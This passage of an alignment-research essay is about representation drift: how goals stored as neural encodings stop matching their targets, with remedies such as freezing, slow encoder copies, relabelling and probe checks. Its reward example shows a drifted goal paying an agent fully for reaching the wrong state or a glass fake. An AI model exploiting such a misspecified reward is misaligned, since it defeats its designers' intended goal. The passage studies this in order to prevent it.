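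Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise just because a network is wider or because researchers pick the best match among more layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Across 204 combinations of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a common global measure and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly place the same things close together, but not at the same distances.

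Even this agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with more pictures in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), and the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model matches it with a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

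Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they apply tests of different strength. The ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction for layers could remove a real trend. In one family of models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. Whether networks converge globally is still an open question.

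Shared architecture can also produce similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612.

A goal about diamonds depends on distinguishing diamond from glass, and agreement between networks is weakest on such fine distinctions. Even full agreement would not solve Fodor's disjunction problem, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Two networks may agree perfectly because both respond to horses and to cows at night.

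### Mice in a maze

Representations drift in animal brains too. In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that ran through a virtual maze day after day. Over several weeks, many of the neurons active at a given point in the maze stopped firing there and others started, but the mice kept choosing the right turns.

Behaviour can survive this drift in at least two ways. The drift may be mostly at right angles to the directions that the rest of the brain reads, as seems to have happened with Tsatsos's probes, or the parts that read the signal may keep adjusting. A mouse that practises every day gets constant feedback, so those parts can adjust after each wrong turn. A goal saved as a list of numbers gets no such correction unless its designers arrange for it.

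### Goals in a learned latent space

Some reinforcement learning agents have goals of exactly this kind. An encoder $\phi$ turns what the agent sees into a short list of numbers, and the agent plans and learns in the space of these lists, its latent space. To set a goal, the designers encode a picture of the desired state as $z_g$ and reward the agent for getting close to it:

$$r = -\,|\phi(s) - z_g|$$

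If the encoder is still learning, a stored goal code can stop matching the goal state. Suppose the designers stored the goal state's code, $(1,0)$, and the encoding then rotates by 60 degrees. The goal state now has the code $(0.5, 0.87)$, at a distance of exactly 1 from the stored one, so an agent that reaches the goal gets a reward of −1. A state that used to have the code $(0.5, -0.87)$ now has the code $(1,0)$, so the agent gets the maximum reward of 0 for going there.

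The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder before setting any goals. This stops the drift, but the agent can then never learn any distinction that the encoder missed. A second remedy is to compute rewards with a slow-moving copy of the encoder. Each update sets the copy's weights to, say, 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current encoder's. The rewards then change smoothly, which makes learning more stable. But after 100 updates the copy's original weights contribute only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of their initial values, so the goal still drifts after a delay.

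The third remedy is relabelling. The designers store the picture of the goal instead of its code, re-encode it after each update, and recalculate the rewards of the agent's stored experiences. In the example, this returns the distance at the goal to zero. The picture is in effect an anchor, so relabelling has the same weakness as other uses of anchors. If the new encoder gives a diamond and a glass copy the same code, the agent gets the full reward for reaching either one.

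This can happen even if the encoder is improving at its own task. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes a latent state that is good enough for predicting observations from one that is good enough for choosing actions. A state can be good enough for prediction without being good enough for action. For instance, a theft from the vault that never showed in any video would matter to the designers, but representing it would not improve the predictions the encoder is trained to make.

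Designers can also limit drift during training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures how far each feature of a language model has moved from its value in a frozen copy of the original, and uses these features to restrain changes as the model learns a series of tasks. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* finds that ordinary fine-tuning makes models much worse at recognizing concepts outside the new task. Realignment could not bring back a concept forgotten in this way. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method based on distance in feature space.

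### What an agent's choices reveal

A 2025 theorem offers a way to avoid the encoding. *General agents contain world models* proves that we can recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices alone, if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and combinations of such sequences. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

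The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. Because it is competent, its first move shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability $P$ of any transition. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 51 subgoals with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a transition probability of one half is accurate to within about 0.11. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the error could be nearly seven times that probability. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may contain no recoverable model.

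Drift doesn't affect this method, because two networks that choose the same actions yield the same model, whatever directions they use inside. For the same reason, designers can't use it, or Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, to find which direction encodes diamonds. The method recovers how likely the agent is to get from one state to another, but the experimenter has to supply the list of states. It therefore can't reveal which concepts the agent uses to group those states, or whether a new network groups them differently. The theorem behind the method also assumes that there are no hidden states, but ARC's vault has one that the camera doesn't show.

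### Telling drift from an ontology shift

If a goal stops working after a network has learned something, the designers need to know whether the encoding has moved or the concepts have changed. They can prepare by saving anchors and a separate set of test cases whose facts they have checked independently, such as stones that a laboratory has examined. Some should be stones that look like diamonds but aren't. After the update, the designers fit a map to the anchors and try three probes on the test cases: the old probe unchanged, the old probe realigned using that map, and a new probe trained on new labelled examples.

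| Old probe | Realigned probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Any drift has missed the probe's direction |
| Fails | Works | Works | The encoding has drifted and the concept is intact |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The network has reorganized the concept, or the map was too simple |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The network has lost the distinction, or the probes were too simple |

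The probes for programming code that needed retraining after the move between models belong in the third row. An agent that has switched from English to French river concepts and no longer measures size belongs in the fourth.

The designers should also compare the realigned probe with the old network's readings. If the probe reproduces those readings and still gets the new stones wrong, the problem is in the pictures, not the encoding. Either the pictures have stopped tracking diamonds, as with the new glass fakes, or they never tracked them as well as people thought.

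The map must not be too flexible. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can usually match 300 anchors exactly even if the pairs are shuffled, so the map has to be tested on cases that aren't anchors. Rotations are more restricted, but we still can't tell from 300 anchors how the encoding has moved in the directions they don't cover.

The check also can't settle a case in which the old concept has two successors. Suppose a network that represented only Newtonian mass learns relativity, and now has one direction for rest mass and another for relativistic mass. If every anchor and every test case is a slow body, a probe along either direction passes, and the change is listed in the table as drift in the encoding even though the network has split the concept. The designers could catch this by testing fast bodies, but only if they already knew that speed mattered.
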